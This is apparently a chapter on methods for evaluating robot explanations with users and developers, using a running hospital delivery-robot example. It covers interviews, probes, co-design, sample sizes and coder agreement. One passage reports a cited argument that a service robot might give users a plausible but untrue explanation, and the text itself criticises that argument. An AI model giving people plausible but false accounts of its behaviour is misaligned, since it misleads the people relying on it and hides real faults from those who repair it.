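With the think-aloud method, people voice their thoughts while they interact with the robot or while they watch a recording of themselves interacting with it. In their 2023 survey, Wachowiak and colleagues advise giving participants a practice exercise first, keeping sessions fairly short, and asking participants to report their thoughts without explaining them. A porter could practise by talking through how he would get from the pharmacy to the X-ray department. During the session, the researcher should say little more than "Please keep talking."

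Asking users to think aloud during the task can reveal momentary confusion, such as "Is it talking to me?", but it may also change how they behave. A porter who has to describe what he notices may look round the corridor more carefully than usual and spot a bed he would otherwise have missed. He also can't comment freely on the robot while wheeling a patient past it.

Speaking over a recording leaves the original encounter undisturbed, but the account may less accurately reflect what the person thought at the time. A porter who has since learned about the bed may sincerely remember having suspected it. Showing the recording soon after the event and pausing it before the outcome could reduce this risk. The 2023 survey describes earlier work in which people played a cooking game with a computer-controlled partner and then talked through a recording. Two annotators used the accounts to mark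 when the player had been confused or the partner had made an error, moments when an explanation might have helped. From the same procedure, the hospital team would learn when to announce something, as well as what to say.

### Observation

An observer by the closed door could note what each person does in the minute after the announcement, such as waiting, opening the door, moving the bed, phoning someone or walking away. These notes would show whether people act on the explanation, without relying on what they remember or say out of politeness. The observer would still not know why a porter looked at the bed and left it there. He may not have connected it with the robot, or may have thought only nurses could move it.

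Researchers often combine observation with interviews. Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, sent two robotic rubbish bins round a plaza in New York, with hidden operators steering them. There were no signs to explain the robots. Cameras on the bins and on a nearby wall recorded what happened, and a third researcher invited people to a very short interview after they had interacted with a bin. The interviewer asked for words they associated with the robots, their likes and dislikes, a rating and any further comments.

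The team collected 274 interactions and 65 interviews with individuals or groups. They analysed the two sets separately at first, because what people say in interviews may not match what they did, and then linked them where they could. They found that people were also reacting to the idea of robotic bins and its consequences for society, and that people wanted details of the deployment because these would affect how they treated the robots. Similarly, a hospital visitor might care less about why the robot has stopped than about who is watching through its camera. An evaluator who asked only about the announcement would probably not learn this.

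Being studied can also change what people do. Gebellí and Ros suspected that their weekly questionnaires encouraged staff to use the robot, and one participant planned to spend part of a weekend shift trying things out. In a hospital, filming may capture patients who have not consented, so written notes may be better even though nobody can replay them.

### Written answers

Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, recruited 372 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them open written questions. Each participant watched a video in which someone asked a robot to hand over a cup and the robot failed to pick it up. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the researchers did not tell participants this. The video had six versions, in which the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at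 it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it, each with or without a headshake.

Participants thought the robot should explain itself, whichever version they had seen. The gestures did not replace an explanation, and viewers interpreted the headshake as disobedience. Han and Yanco then asked participants why they wanted the robot to explain itself, and 353 people answered in their own words. An answer could contain several reasons.

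| Reason for wanting an explanation | People | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| The failure was not what they expected | 98 | 26.3% |
| To confirm that the robot would do the task, do it correctly or be able to do it | 82 | 22% |
| To understand the robot better | 53 | 14.3% |
| To fix the robot or get it fixed | 43 | 11.6% |
| To correct something they themselves had done | 21 | 5.6% |

A yes-or-no question about whether the robot should explain would have hidden these differences. People who want to fix the robot or correct their own request need to know what they can do, so "Please move the cup closer" would help them much more than "I could not pick up the cup." The counts show how many participants thought of each reason, not how many would agree with it. Han and Yanco note that more participants might have chosen some of the rarer reasons if they had been given a list.

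Researchers cannot follow up on written answers, so the question has to be clear on its own. Kopecka and Such first asked, "How should the robot explain this action?" When the action was suggesting a popular café nearby, a participant in a five-person pilot wrote, "Try this cafe," which the robot might say but which does not explain the suggestion. The researchers changed the question to "Why did the robot do it?", ran another pilot with five people for each of the three robots, and found no need for further changes. They kept a separate instruction asking for the explanation participants would expect from the robot. Without it, participants might have answered the new question with their own theories about the robot.

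For the 2025 dataset, participants had to write four questions about every scene, two directly related to it and two going beyond it. This ensured that everyone contributed, but anyone with nothing to ask had to make something up. The dataset is therefore better evidence of the range of possible questions than of how often people would ask them. The researchers discarded 144 of the 2,037 questions, most of them requests such as "Could you clean the fridge?" Even among the rest, it was sometimes unclear what a participant wanted to know. The researchers suggest that future studies also ask for an example of a satisfying answer. A form for porters could do this by asking, "What would you have liked the robot to say?"

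Questions should also invite praise and criticism equally. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a survey of caregivers, included an optional question about why they would accept or reject each robot for care work, which leaves room for both. Another question, on whether caregivers saw any risks or ethical concerns, invites only criticism, and a respondent in a hurry can answer it with "no". A balanced question about the hospital robot might be "What could go better or worse on your ward because of this robot?"

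### Co-design on a hospital ward

In co-design, also known as participatory design, users help make the design decisions instead of only commenting on the results. The co-design on the Spanish ward lasted eight months, followed by a two-month evaluation. Gebellí and Ros describe the whole project, while *Co-designing Explainable Robots* (Gebellí, Ros and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the explanations.

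The researchers visited the ward and discussed possible tasks with managers, the head nurse and a geriatrician. They then spent three weeks preparing a robot they could steer by hand and a simple phone app for the staff. For a week they brought the robot to the ward for four hours a day, at different times between 9 a.m. and midnight, on weekdays and weekends. Staff were too busy for meetings, so the researchers followed them with the robot and tried out tasks as occasions arose.

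Some ideas that had seemed sensible proved impractical this week. Staff had wanted the robot to deliver things to patients, but most patients could not reach the robot to take them. Entering a destination and waiting for the robot also took staff longer than carrying the item themselves. Interviews in a meeting room might well have missed these problems and led to explanations for a delivery service that nobody would use. The group settled on a robot that would patrol the rooms and send an alarm to the staff's phones if it detected a person on the floor.

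In a workshop, staff and researchers acted out situations with the robot to find out where its behaviour might be unclear. The researchers kept a table of these situations, with 37 entries for the nursing staff alone. Each entry listed the questions a nurse might ask, with ratings from 0 to 5 for how likely the situation was and how serious the confusion would be. The average of the two ratings determined which entries to test first. One entry concerned a false alarm about a patient who was sitting in a chair. A nurse might ask what the robot had detected and why it had reported the person as being on the floor. Likelihood and seriousness were both rated 3.

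Averaging likelihood and seriousness can hide rare but serious problems. Suppose the hospital team gave "the robot waits at a closed door" a likelihood of 4 and a seriousness of 2, and "the robot waits with urgent medicines and nobody realises" a likelihood of 1 and a seriousness of 5. Both would average 3. Gebellí and colleagues mention using the higher of the two numbers instead in some applications. The situations would then score 4 and 5, and the urgent medicines would come first.

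To test the phone app, the researchers spent a day on the ward without the robot and simulated eight alarms and six patrol settings from their laptops. They did this four times with different staff, changing the app between rounds where they could. The staff confirmed that a picture of what the robot had detected helped them decide whether to act. They also asked for the location in the phone notification and for different sounds for different alarms, so that they could tell what had happened without unlocking the phone.

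Managers were generally interested in explanations they could consult after an incident, while nursing staff preferred a robot that performed better. When members of the group disagreed, the researchers explained the technical limits and left the decision to the hospital's usual hierarchy. This is practical but gives managers more say than the people who answer the alarms. Patients had no formal part in the design.

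The project shows that co-design can uncover needs that engineers and managers overlook. It had no second ward for comparison, so it does not show that the resulting explanations were better than those from a cheaper method. Staff shared all their ideas only after working with the researchers for several days. People still found things to change once the finished robot was running, such as a screen that was too bright at night.

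People who have helped to design explanations are also poor judges of whether newcomers will understand them. The participants in the 14-week healthcare project had attended sessions on robot technology and hospital workflows, which most of their colleagues had not. Gebellí and colleagues recommend that people from outside the design process carry out the final evaluation. A small ward may have few such people, and in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) tracked the understanding of the unit's own nursing staff over five weeks of using the robot.

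### How many people to ask

Researchers often continue interviewing until they reach saturation, the point at which further participants add few or no new ideas. A simple calculation shows how much a given number of interviews is likely to miss. If a share *p* of users would raise a certain problem, the chance that one randomly chosen user does not raise it is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* users raises it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of hearing about it at least once is

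1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose 15% of porters would say they did not know whether the robot was speaking to them. With 12 interviews, the chance that at least one porter mentions this is about 86% (1 − 0.85¹²). For a problem that only 5% would raise, the chance is about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²).

| Share who would raise the problem | 6 interviews | 12 interviews | 24 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
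| 15% | 62% | 86% | 98% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% |

The team would need 45 interviews to have a 90% chance of hearing about the problem that 5% of porters would raise. Finding every problem is also less likely than finding a particular one. With 12 interviews, the team would have an 86% chance of hearing about a problem that 15% of porters would raise. If there were ten such problems, all unrelated, those interviews would reveal eight or nine of them on average, but all ten only about 22% of the time.

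The formula assumes that the researchers choose participants at random from a large group, that participants do not influence one another's answers, and that the researchers recognise the problem whenever someone mentions it. Hospital studies rarely meet these conditions. If only night porters have trouble with the announcement, 12 interviews with day porters will not reveal it. If porters discuss the robot over lunch, their 12 accounts may contain fewer than 12 independent views. *p* is the share of people who would mention the problem in that particular interview, so a better question can increase *p* even if the robot stays the same.

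The same number of interviews is more likely to uncover a rare problem in a small workforce. If the hospital has 20 porters and only one would raise a problem, interviewing 12 chosen at random gives a 60% chance of including that person, compared with 46% under the formula for a large group.

The team also does not know *p* in advance, but earlier studies can give a rough idea. In Han and Yanco's study, 5.6% of participants wanted an explanation so that they could correct their own actions. A sample of twelve from the same group would have had only about an even chance of including anyone who gave this reason. Of the 106 different reasons the researchers labelled, 55 appeared only once in 353 answers, so by that standard even hundreds of participants did not exhaust people's ideas. With broader labels, the researchers would have counted fewer distinct ideas and reached saturation sooner.

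For this reason, hearing nothing new in the last few interviews is weak evidence that nothing remains to be found. Suppose the hospital team stops after three interviews in a row without a new problem. If 5% of porters would raise a particular problem, there is an 86% chance that none of three randomly chosen porters will mention it. If missing such a problem could delay urgent medicines, the team should seek out the people most likely to have met it, such as night staff and porters with hearing loss, rather than rely on a random sample to include them.

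## Asking developers to criticise explanations

A porter can say that the robot's announcement never made him think of the bed, but he cannot check whether the bed affected the robot's decision. An engineer can open the logs, find the route the software rejected, and rerun the planning software without the bed. If the robot then takes the side corridor, the bed was one of the causes of the stop, and the short announcement left it out.

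### What developers can and cannot judge

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only an explanation's plausibility. This applies to an engineer who only reads the explanation, but less to one who tests it on the robot, which is the main reason to ask developers as well as users. Developers can also say whether an explanation would help them fix a fault, because they would have to fix it.

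Some evidence suggests that developers agree about the causes of errors. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), a study of how programmers deal with confusing faults, cites work by Böhme and colleagues in which developers gave essentially the same explanation for an error. That work concerned ordinary software, and robots are harder to diagnose. In *SPINE* (2026), people tried to repair robot arms with known faults, and seven who had an AI coding assistant averaged a success score of only 0.36 out of 1 on a software fault involving a mismatched connection setting and a busy port.

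Explanations are even harder to judge when a robot has learned its behaviour. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that watching such a robot fail reveals little about what went wrong inside its software. They built a tool that links patterns of internal activity to the robot's movements and surroundings. Without a similar tool, an engineer who says that an explanation "sounds right" may know little more about the cause of a failure than the porter does.

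Developers are poorly placed to judge whether a newcomer can follow an explanation. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) observe in *HEXAR* that users generally don't know which software components a robot has. They ask why it did not go to the kitchen, whereas a developer might ask why the software that works out positions ("pose estimation") failed. Developers who use that term every day may not notice that it needs explaining.

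Developers may also want more from an explanation than users do. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that a service robot might do better to give its user an easily accepted explanation than a true one, provided it accounts for the behaviour plausibly enough. An engineer should reject an untrue explanation, however plausible, because it could send her to the wrong part of the software. Giving porters such explanations is also risky if they might act on them.

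### Twenty-nine experts on motion planning

The study by Brandão and colleagues that asked specialists about two paths round a table is the most detailed example of developers criticising robot explanations. Thirty-one people began its online questionnaire. The researchers excluded two with less than a year's experience of motion planning, and the remaining 29 had a median of four years.

The questionnaire combined open questions with probes. A probe is a concrete example, such as a robot path with a proposed explanation, that an evaluator shows people to draw out specific criticism. The open questions and the probes produced different answers.

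| What the researchers asked for | What participants typically offered |
|---|---|
| Usual reasons for failures and unexpected movements | Causes in the algorithm, such as approximate collision checks |
| Explanations that would be useful if the planner gave them | Causes in the surroundings, such as clutter or an object that is too far away, and pictures of the problem area |
| Other behaviour that needs explaining | Long computing times and high costs |
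| Why a planner might return path A when path B is the best one | The starting guess, the cost weights, an object hidden from view, chance, or too few samples |

The first two rows matter for anyone writing interview questions. When the researchers asked why planners fail, the experts talked mostly about algorithms, but when asked what a planner should tell them, many talked about the scene in front of the robot. The hospital's engineer might say that the robot stopped because a clearance check failed, but prefer the message "bed in side corridor".

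The reasons in the last row were new, even though participants had already answered several open questions. Brandão and colleagues conclude that explanations can be very specific to a problem, and that designers may need to study each application early. The probes always came after the open questions, so some of the new reasons may have emerged because participants had been thinking for longer. But participants were unlikely to suggest that an object was hidden from view before seeing a picture. Some participants also answered that path A was cheaper or safer, which contradicted the premise that B was the best path. They may have misread the question or doubted the premise, and an interviewer could have found out which.

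The researchers then showed participants four explanations that software had generated, and asked for criticism.

The first explanation concerned the planner's time budget. The robot had to reach for a shelf behind a table, and the planner tried random positions and kept improving its path until time ran out. With ten seconds, it went round one side of the table, but the user had expected a different path. Brandão, Canal and colleagues describe in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* how the software reran the planner with more time until, after about 30 seconds, it found a path close to the expected one. The explanation was that the planner had had too little time and would have found that path with more than 30 seconds.

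Three participants wanted to know why the other path took longer to find. One expert wrote that runtime is "usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem". Another participant asked whether the explanation could be trusted, and another suggested adding examples of similar situations.

The explanation was true, in that more time did produce the expected path. But an engineer who simply allowed more time might never learn that the gap beside the table was too narrow, and would meet the same delay at the next table. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, make a similar distinction with a delivery example. "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" only describes the difference between two plans, while a weight limit on a bridge causes it. They test a suspected cause by removing it and seeing how much of the difference between the plans disappears:

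share explained = 1 − (difference after removal ÷ original difference).

Suppose a delivery takes 40 minutes with Truck 1 and 60 with Truck 2. If both take 40 minutes without the weight limit, the limit explains the whole 20-minute difference (1 − 0/20 = 1). If removing some other restriction leaves a difference of 15 minutes, that restriction explains a quarter of the original difference (1 − 15/20 = 0.25).

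This test would not have settled the experts' complaint, because extending the time budget also removed the whole difference between the robot's paths. The experts wanted an underlying cause that would also help them with the next problem. Evaluators therefore need to ask developers whether a stated cause is real and whether knowing it is enough.

In the second problem, the robot had to grasp the handle of a washing machine. A user might have expected it to approach from the front, but it took a more curved path. The explanation was that this path had a lower cost than the frontal one. Participants wanted to see what made up the cost, for example that turning the robot's base had a lower cost than moving it.

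Brandão and colleagues report that experts disagreed about whether the explanation suited lay users. One thought a lay user would find the language hard to understand, while another thought the explanation suited lay users better than experts, who might find it trivial. The first may have been thinking of the wording and the second of the content. Both were guessing about other people, and asking a few lay users could have settled the matter.

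The third problem involved conflicting constraints. The robot failed to reach a water tap while obeying a speed limit and avoiding collisions. The software tried all eight combinations of the three constraints and chose one that still avoided collisions, dropped few constraints and brought the hand close to the tap. It reported that the problem would be solvable without the speed limit if the target were moved 15 centimetres.

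Three participants wanted to know why the constraints conflicted. One suggested that the robot say how far the tap was beyond the arm's maximum reach. Two were unsure how much the robot should reveal, since there might be many ways to make the problem solvable. This difficulty grows quickly with the number of constraints, since ten constraints have 1,024 combinations.

In the last problem, an arm had to move from above a table to below it. The planner started with a straight line between the two positions and tried to improve it, but got stuck. The software then tried random starting guesses until one worked, and explained that the original guess had caused the failure. Developers mostly objected that the planner should have tried other guesses instead of failing and explaining why. A rating scale for the explanation's clarity would not have captured this, because they were objecting to the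 robot's behaviour.

Seven of the 29 experts said that explanations should give advice on what to change. They suggested hints about the algorithm's settings and messages such as "the robot could grasp the object if it were two centimetres closer". Others might have agreed if the researchers had asked about advice. Advice also has to be usable. Three of the four generated explanations included a change that would have helped, but one of those changes was to remove a speed limit, which an engineer may have good reason to keep.

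Brandão and colleagues also report satisfaction ratings, apparently from the same questionnaire. The median was 6 out of 7 for each of the four explanations, compared with 4 for how well participants' existing planners explained failures. A team with only these ratings might have concluded that the four explanations were equally good and needed little work. The comparison with existing planners is rough, because participants judged their existing planners from memory and the new explanations from prepared examples.

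### Planning for many robots

When hundreds of robots share a warehouse, one robot's detour can delay dozens of others. In *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) carried out a two-stage study of explanations for this kind of multi-robot planning.

The researchers first interviewed four experts for about an hour each. Three led research in industry, and the fourth was a professor with close industry links. Together, the experts had worked on warehouses, mining, construction, transport and computer games. The researchers asked how they used planning software, what went wrong with it, and who might want to know why. From the answers, the researchers drafted a list of questions and explanations, and built three simple programs that generated the kinds of explanations the experts had mentioned.

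Ten experts then completed a questionnaire. They watched animated examples of robots' paths, explained the behaviour in their own words, and then criticised the generated explanations. Finally, they commented on the draft list, which gave them something definite to correct. This order let them offer their own reasons before the researchers' ideas could influence them.

The researchers compared the resulting questions with those in published work on explaining such plans. Earlier papers had mostly asked why a plan was possible, impossible or not the best one, or why a robot waited so long. The experts had more than 20 other kinds of question, including these:

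| Subject | Question that earlier research had overlooked |
|---|---|
| Events | Why is there congestion in this area? |
| Repeated behaviour | Why does this robot always get precedence? |
| The algorithm | Why does it take so long to find a path on this map? |
| Design | Why do I need this many robots? |

The question about computing time did not come up in the interviews, but four of the ten questionnaire participants added it. This is a good reason to include a second stage, even after long interviews with senior people.

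The researchers changed some questions before listing them. They treated explanations as answers to "why" questions, so they reworded "What should I change about the input to get behaviour X?" as "Why did I not get behaviour X?", with the required change as the answer. This made the list tidier but hid how often people had asked for advice. An evaluator who wants to know what developers need should keep the developers' original wording alongside any new label.

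Participants criticised the generated explanations for mostly describing how one robot affected another, when they wanted to know about all the robots that mattered. Several said that congestion often begins with one event, such as a robot blocking a path, and that an explanation should identify it. They also admitted that, with hundreds of robots, even experts may not know what a good plan looks like, so their ability to judge causes is limited in conventional software as well as in learned robots.

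One interviewee, P3, who had worked on mining and transport, questioned whether explanations were the priority. P3 thought that, where people work alongside robots, it was potentially more urgent for robots to behave as people expect, so that nobody needs an explanation. Brandao and colleagues reply that people may be able to predict complex behaviour only after long experience, and that explanations could shorten this period.

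Both views have some merit for the hospital robot. If it always pulled over to the same side of a closed door and showed the same light while waiting, regular staff would soon stop wondering about it. A visitor would still not know what it was doing, and neither would a porter on the day it behaved differently. But P3's objection gives the team a reason to ask whether changing the robot would help more than improving the announcement, a question that would never come up in a study comparing two wordings.

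### Using explanations to find faults

In both studies, experts commented on explanations without having to repair anything. The three surveys in *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) come closer to a practical test, though they concern prediction software rather than robots.

The first survey found high demand for explanations among developers and ordinary users. People with more technical knowledge wanted fewer explanations of conventional software, such as email, but wanted them for AI about as much as everyone else did.

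In the second survey, 17 computer science students and professionals examined two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each piece of input contributed to a prediction. About half thought the tools were helpful, and about half saw no immediate benefit. Half of the more experienced participants thought the tools would be of some use for finding faults, while all of the less experienced participants were unsure or sceptical.

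In the third survey, 21 participants used the tools to check software that predicted house prices. Weber had introduced faults into the data, for example by swapping the labels for longitude and number of households. Participants said they understood the software well and found the explanations plausible. But only two found one of the faults using SHAP, and only one did using LIME.

The result shows that a developer's feeling that she understands a system is poor evidence that she could find a fault in it. Two-thirds of these participants were students, and neither tool was designed mainly for debugging, so experienced engineers may not do as badly with a robot's explanations. Weber also suspects that experienced developers may use explanations to confirm what they already believe. An engineer who thinks the laser scanner is unreliable may read "the door is closed" as support for her theory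 and never look at the planner.

A similar gap appears in *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025), which tested a language-model assistant that explains faults in robots running on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software framework. The researchers corrupted, delayed or dropped sensor data in a simulation, or crashed part of the software. The assistant detected every type of fault, but its average score for discovering that someone had introduced the fault on purpose was only 18%.

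Three people who used ROS every day tried the assistant on corrupted camera images and gave it an average of 4 out of 5. In the separate test, the assistant scored zero on finding the true cause of this fault, among others. The users may still have had good reason to like it, because it usually identified the right component and type of error, which narrows the search. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana did not treat finding the true cause as a main measure, because deliberate sabotage is unlike most real faults. But an evaluator who saw only the 4 out of 5 could easily assume that the assistant had found the cause. Comments from the three users might have shown why they rated it highly.

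In Scheltinga's (2024) master's thesis, *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 17 people with robotics training saw five navigation scenarios, each with part of the robot's log, a question and two possible answers. They rated both answers, chose one and briefly explained their choice. For one scenario, preferences were almost evenly split. Some participants liked the more detailed answer because it gave context, and others liked the plainer one because it was concise and clear. An average would have wrongly suggested that the difference between the answers did not matter to participants.

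Giving participants the log was a good idea because it let them check the answers. They rated the two answers about equally accurate in every scenario. Scheltinga compared two versions that were both meant to be correct, so these ratings do not show whether participants would have noticed a false answer.

### A probe for the hospital robot

The hospital team could use the same methods to test an explanation written for engineers. As in the interviews with porters, open questions should come first, such as "Tell me about the last time you had to find out why the robot stopped." The team could then show a probe like this one, with the second part on a new page:

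> *Part 1.* The robot was carrying medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It stopped at a closed door and waited for six minutes. Here are a map of the area and the robot's log for that period.
>
> Why do you think the robot waited? What in the log makes you think so? How sure are you?
>
> *Part 2.* The robot gave this explanation: "I waited because waiting had a lower cost (40) than returning to the pharmacy (55)."
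>
> What would you keep, change or add? What would you do next, if anything? How could you check whether the explanation is correct?

The first part records the engineer's own diagnosis before the robot's explanation can influence it. Asking what she would do next shows whether the explanation leads to a repair. If she says she would "look into it", the explanation probably didn't give her enough information.

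The team should then let the hospital's engineer run the check she proposed. Many experts in the 2021 study said they would look for the cause of a failure by relaxing or removing constraints and rerunning the planner. The engineer could do this in simulation, first without the bed, then with the door open, and then with a lower penalty for returning to the pharmacy. If each change alters the robot's behaviour, all three factors played a part, and the explanation included only one.

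Engineers' comments will call for different responses:

| Possible comment | What the team could do |
|---|---|
| "Why wasn't the side corridor an option?" | Add the rejected route and the reason, such as 26 cm of clearance where the robot needs 30 |
| "Where does 55 come from?" | Show what makes up the cost, and check that the setting is still sensible |
| "Tell me what to change." | Name a change that the engineer is allowed to make |
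| "It should have asked someone to move the bed." | Consider changing the robot's behaviour before rewording the explanation |
| "A porter wouldn't understand this." | Show the explanation to porters |

At least one probe should contain a false explanation, such as a low battery when the log shows that the battery was nearly full. Engineers who accept it are probably judging plausibility, so their approval of the other explanations deserves less weight. The team should tell the engineers afterwards which explanation was false, so that nobody replaces a healthy battery.

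### Who the developers are

Brandão's team used snowball recruitment for both of their expert studies, sending the questionnaire to researchers they knew, who passed it on to others. Specialists in motion planning are hard to find by other means, but people in the same network may have learned the same methods and read the same papers, and they may be reluctant to criticise a colleague's project harshly. The team stopped recruiting when they reached saturation, which may show only that one circle of colleagues had run out of new ideas. Asking participants how they heard about the study would at least let readers see how many were friends of the team.

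These networks were also largely academic. In the 2021 study, 28 of the 29 participants were students or researchers at universities, and one worked in industry. A doctoral student who develops planning algorithms may want to know why two constraints conflict, while a technician whose robot has stopped when a ward needs medicines may just want to know which button to press. Interviewees in the 2022 study named warehouse engineers, layout designers and game designers as likely users of explanations, but the researchers left studies of these groups for later. The hospital team should include the technicians who restart the robot, even if they have never seen its source code.

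Developers who judge their own system may also overlook gaps in its explanations. The engineer who set the penalty for returning to the pharmacy knows what "55" means, and can fill in from memory whatever the explanation leaves out. She may defend the setting when someone questions it. Yet she is also the most likely to notice that a stated cause is impossible. The team could therefore ask her to check the facts, and ask an engineer from another project whether the explanation is complete. Automatic grading doesn't remove the problem. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana had a second language model score many of their assistant's answers, but they checked whether those scores were reasonable against their own assessment.

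The last mistake is to treat enthusiasm for an idea as proof that it works. Participants in the 2022 study predicted that explanations would be "extremely helpful" for developing and comparing algorithms, but they had seen a few simple examples and had not used any in their work. Their optimism is a good reason to build a prototype, and Brandão and Setiawan used it that way in a later paper. In the abstract, which appears in Civic and Responsible AI's publication list *Explainable robotics*, they cite user studies showing that explanations would be a "welcome tool" and then propose new ways to generate them.

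Other studies on the same list tested whether explanations helped. Eifler and colleagues compared people who planned with and without explanations, with 100 participants in each of three settings, and found that those with explanations identified better compromises between competing goals. Wu and Brandão generated explanations that attributed failures to a robot's design, such as arms that were too short, and reported that these helped users understand the cause better than other methods. These results concern particular explanations for particular tasks, so they do not show that the 2022 experts were right about planning for many robots. The hospital team would have to give its own explanations to engineers with a real fault to repair to find out whether they work.

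## Analysing and reporting what people said

After a few weeks of interviews and observation, the hospital team has several hours of recordings, a notebook of observations and some written forms. It now has to turn these into findings it could use to change the robot. If the team just reads through the material and picks out memorable remarks, it will probably pick the ones it already agreed with.

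### From recordings to themes

The first step is to transcribe the recordings. Speech-recognition software can do most of this, but a transcript contains only words. If a porter says "it was waiting for that" and points at the bed, the transcript won't include the gesture unless someone adds a note.

The researcher then codes the transcript and keeps a codebook that defines each label. For example, "unsure how to help" might apply to speakers who did not know whether or how to get the robot moving, but not to those who knew but were too busy.

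Next, the researcher groups the labels into themes. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) points out that themes need not come from the most common labels, only from those that matter to the research question. A theme is better when it makes a claim that other comments could contradict, such as "Staff know why the robot has stopped but not how to get it moving", than when it only names a topic, such as "The door".

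The researcher should look for comments that contradict a theme before settling on it. Finally, the researcher should return to the recordings to check that the important passages mean what they seem to mean in the transcript.

### Six comments about the hospital robot

Here are six invented comments from people who heard the robot announce, "I have stopped because the door is closed."

| Speaker | Comment | Label |
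|---|---|---|
| Porter A | "I could see the door. Why didn't it go round?" | Other route not explained |
| Porter B | "Was I meant to do something, or just leave it?" | Unsure how to help |
| Porter C | "I moved the bed later because it was in my way. I didn't know the robot wanted to get past." | Bed not connected with robot |
| Porter D | "It said the door was closed, so I opened it and off it went." | Announcement led to action |
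| Nurse | "I was on the other side. I had no idea my medicines were out there." | Delay unknown on ward |
| Visitor | "Oh, lovely, it talks." | Likes the voice |

The comments from porters A, B and C suggest the theme that staff do not know how to get the robot moving. Porter D's comment contradicts this, because the short announcement told him all he needed. Suppose the observation notes show that D met the robot at an ordinary door, while the other three met it at a door locked for cleaning. The researcher can then narrow the theme to "when staff cannot open the door, the announcement does not tell them what else would help". The narrower theme is more useful to the designers, and the researcher would have missed it by setting D's comment aside as an exception.

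The nurse's comment belongs to a different theme: the person waiting for the delivery cannot hear the announcement. The visitor's comment looks like praise, but on the recording the visitor sounds sarcastic and sighs. The researcher changes the label to "irritated by the voice" and looks for similar reactions elsewhere.

By the criteria the team set before the study, porter C's comment favours the long announcement, which mentions the bed. But porter B wanted to know whether to do anything, and the long announcement's ending, "so I am waiting", doesn't tell him. A third version might suit both porters: "The door is closed and a bed is blocking the side corridor. Please open the door or move the bed." No rewording would help the nurse, who needs a message on the ward's phone. The team would still have to test both changes, because none of the six people has experienced either.

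Another researcher might have grouped A and C under "the bed is missing from the explanation" and left B out. That grouping also fits the comments, but it would have led the team to adopt the long announcement. Researchers should therefore record why they grouped labels as they did.

### Fixed categories and emerging ones

The labels in the table came from the comments themselves, which is called inductive coding. In deductive coding, researchers start with a fixed set of categories and decide which ones apply to each passage. The hospital team could have started with the four things evaluators can judge about an explanation: its content, effects, faithfulness and timing.

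Fixed categories make it easier to compare studies, to see whether a new announcement has reduced a known complaint, and to share the work among several coders. But they can hide new findings. A coder with those four categories might file the nurse's comment under "timing", even though the announcement came at the right moment but did not reach her.

Emerging categories suit an early study, when the team does not yet know what people will complain about. However, the researcher's own interests influence which categories emerge. An engineer who has spent months on the route planner may notice every remark about routes and miss the ones about noise.

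Many teams combine the two. The hospital team could develop and define labels from the first ten interviews, then apply them to the rest, with an extra label for anything that does not fit. If many passages start to receive that extra label, the team needs to revise the codebook and recode the earlier interviews.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people who apply the same codebook may still label a comment differently. For example, two coders who read the same 100 comments might disagree about which speakers were saying that the announcement left out something they needed.

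| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder 1: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 50 = 80 comments, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Some of this agreement could be due to chance. If each coder had said "yes" to 40 comments at random, both would have said "yes" to about 16% of them (0.40 × 0.40) and "no" to about 36% (0.60 × 0.60). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

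Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". McDonald and colleagues point out that Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". If the two coders had agreed on two more comments, one "yes" and one "no", kappa would have been about 0.63 and the same codebook would have counted as substantially reliable.

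Kappa also depends on how common a label is. Suppose the coders again agree on 80 comments and split 10–10 on the rest, but both say "yes" to only five and "no" to 75. Each coder says "yes" 15 times, chance agreement rises to 0.745, and kappa falls to about 0.22.

This happens with real data too. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's scores for 60 interviews with those of human experts. On one topic, the model and the experts agreed 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20. With a different procedure, agreement rose to 97%, a net change of about two interviews, and kappa rose to 0.49. To interpret a kappa value, readers therefore need the table of labels, or at least the percentage agreement and how common each label was.

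### The dispute over agreement scores

Researchers disagree about whether measures of agreement between coders are a fair test of interpretive work. McDonald and colleagues examined papers from two leading conferences on how people use computers. Of the 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, only 32 reported such a measure, and six of those gave only a percentage or did not name the method.

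McDonald and colleagues see good reasons to measure agreement in some studies. When coders divide a large set of comments between them, an agreement score shows whether they are applying the labels in the same way. When findings depend on how often a theme occurs, the accuracy of the counts depends on the labelling. A second coder can also keep a researcher from finding only what she hoped for. Disagreements are useful too. If the hospital's coders disagree about porter A's comment, they may discover that their definition leaves unclear whether a question counts as a complaint.

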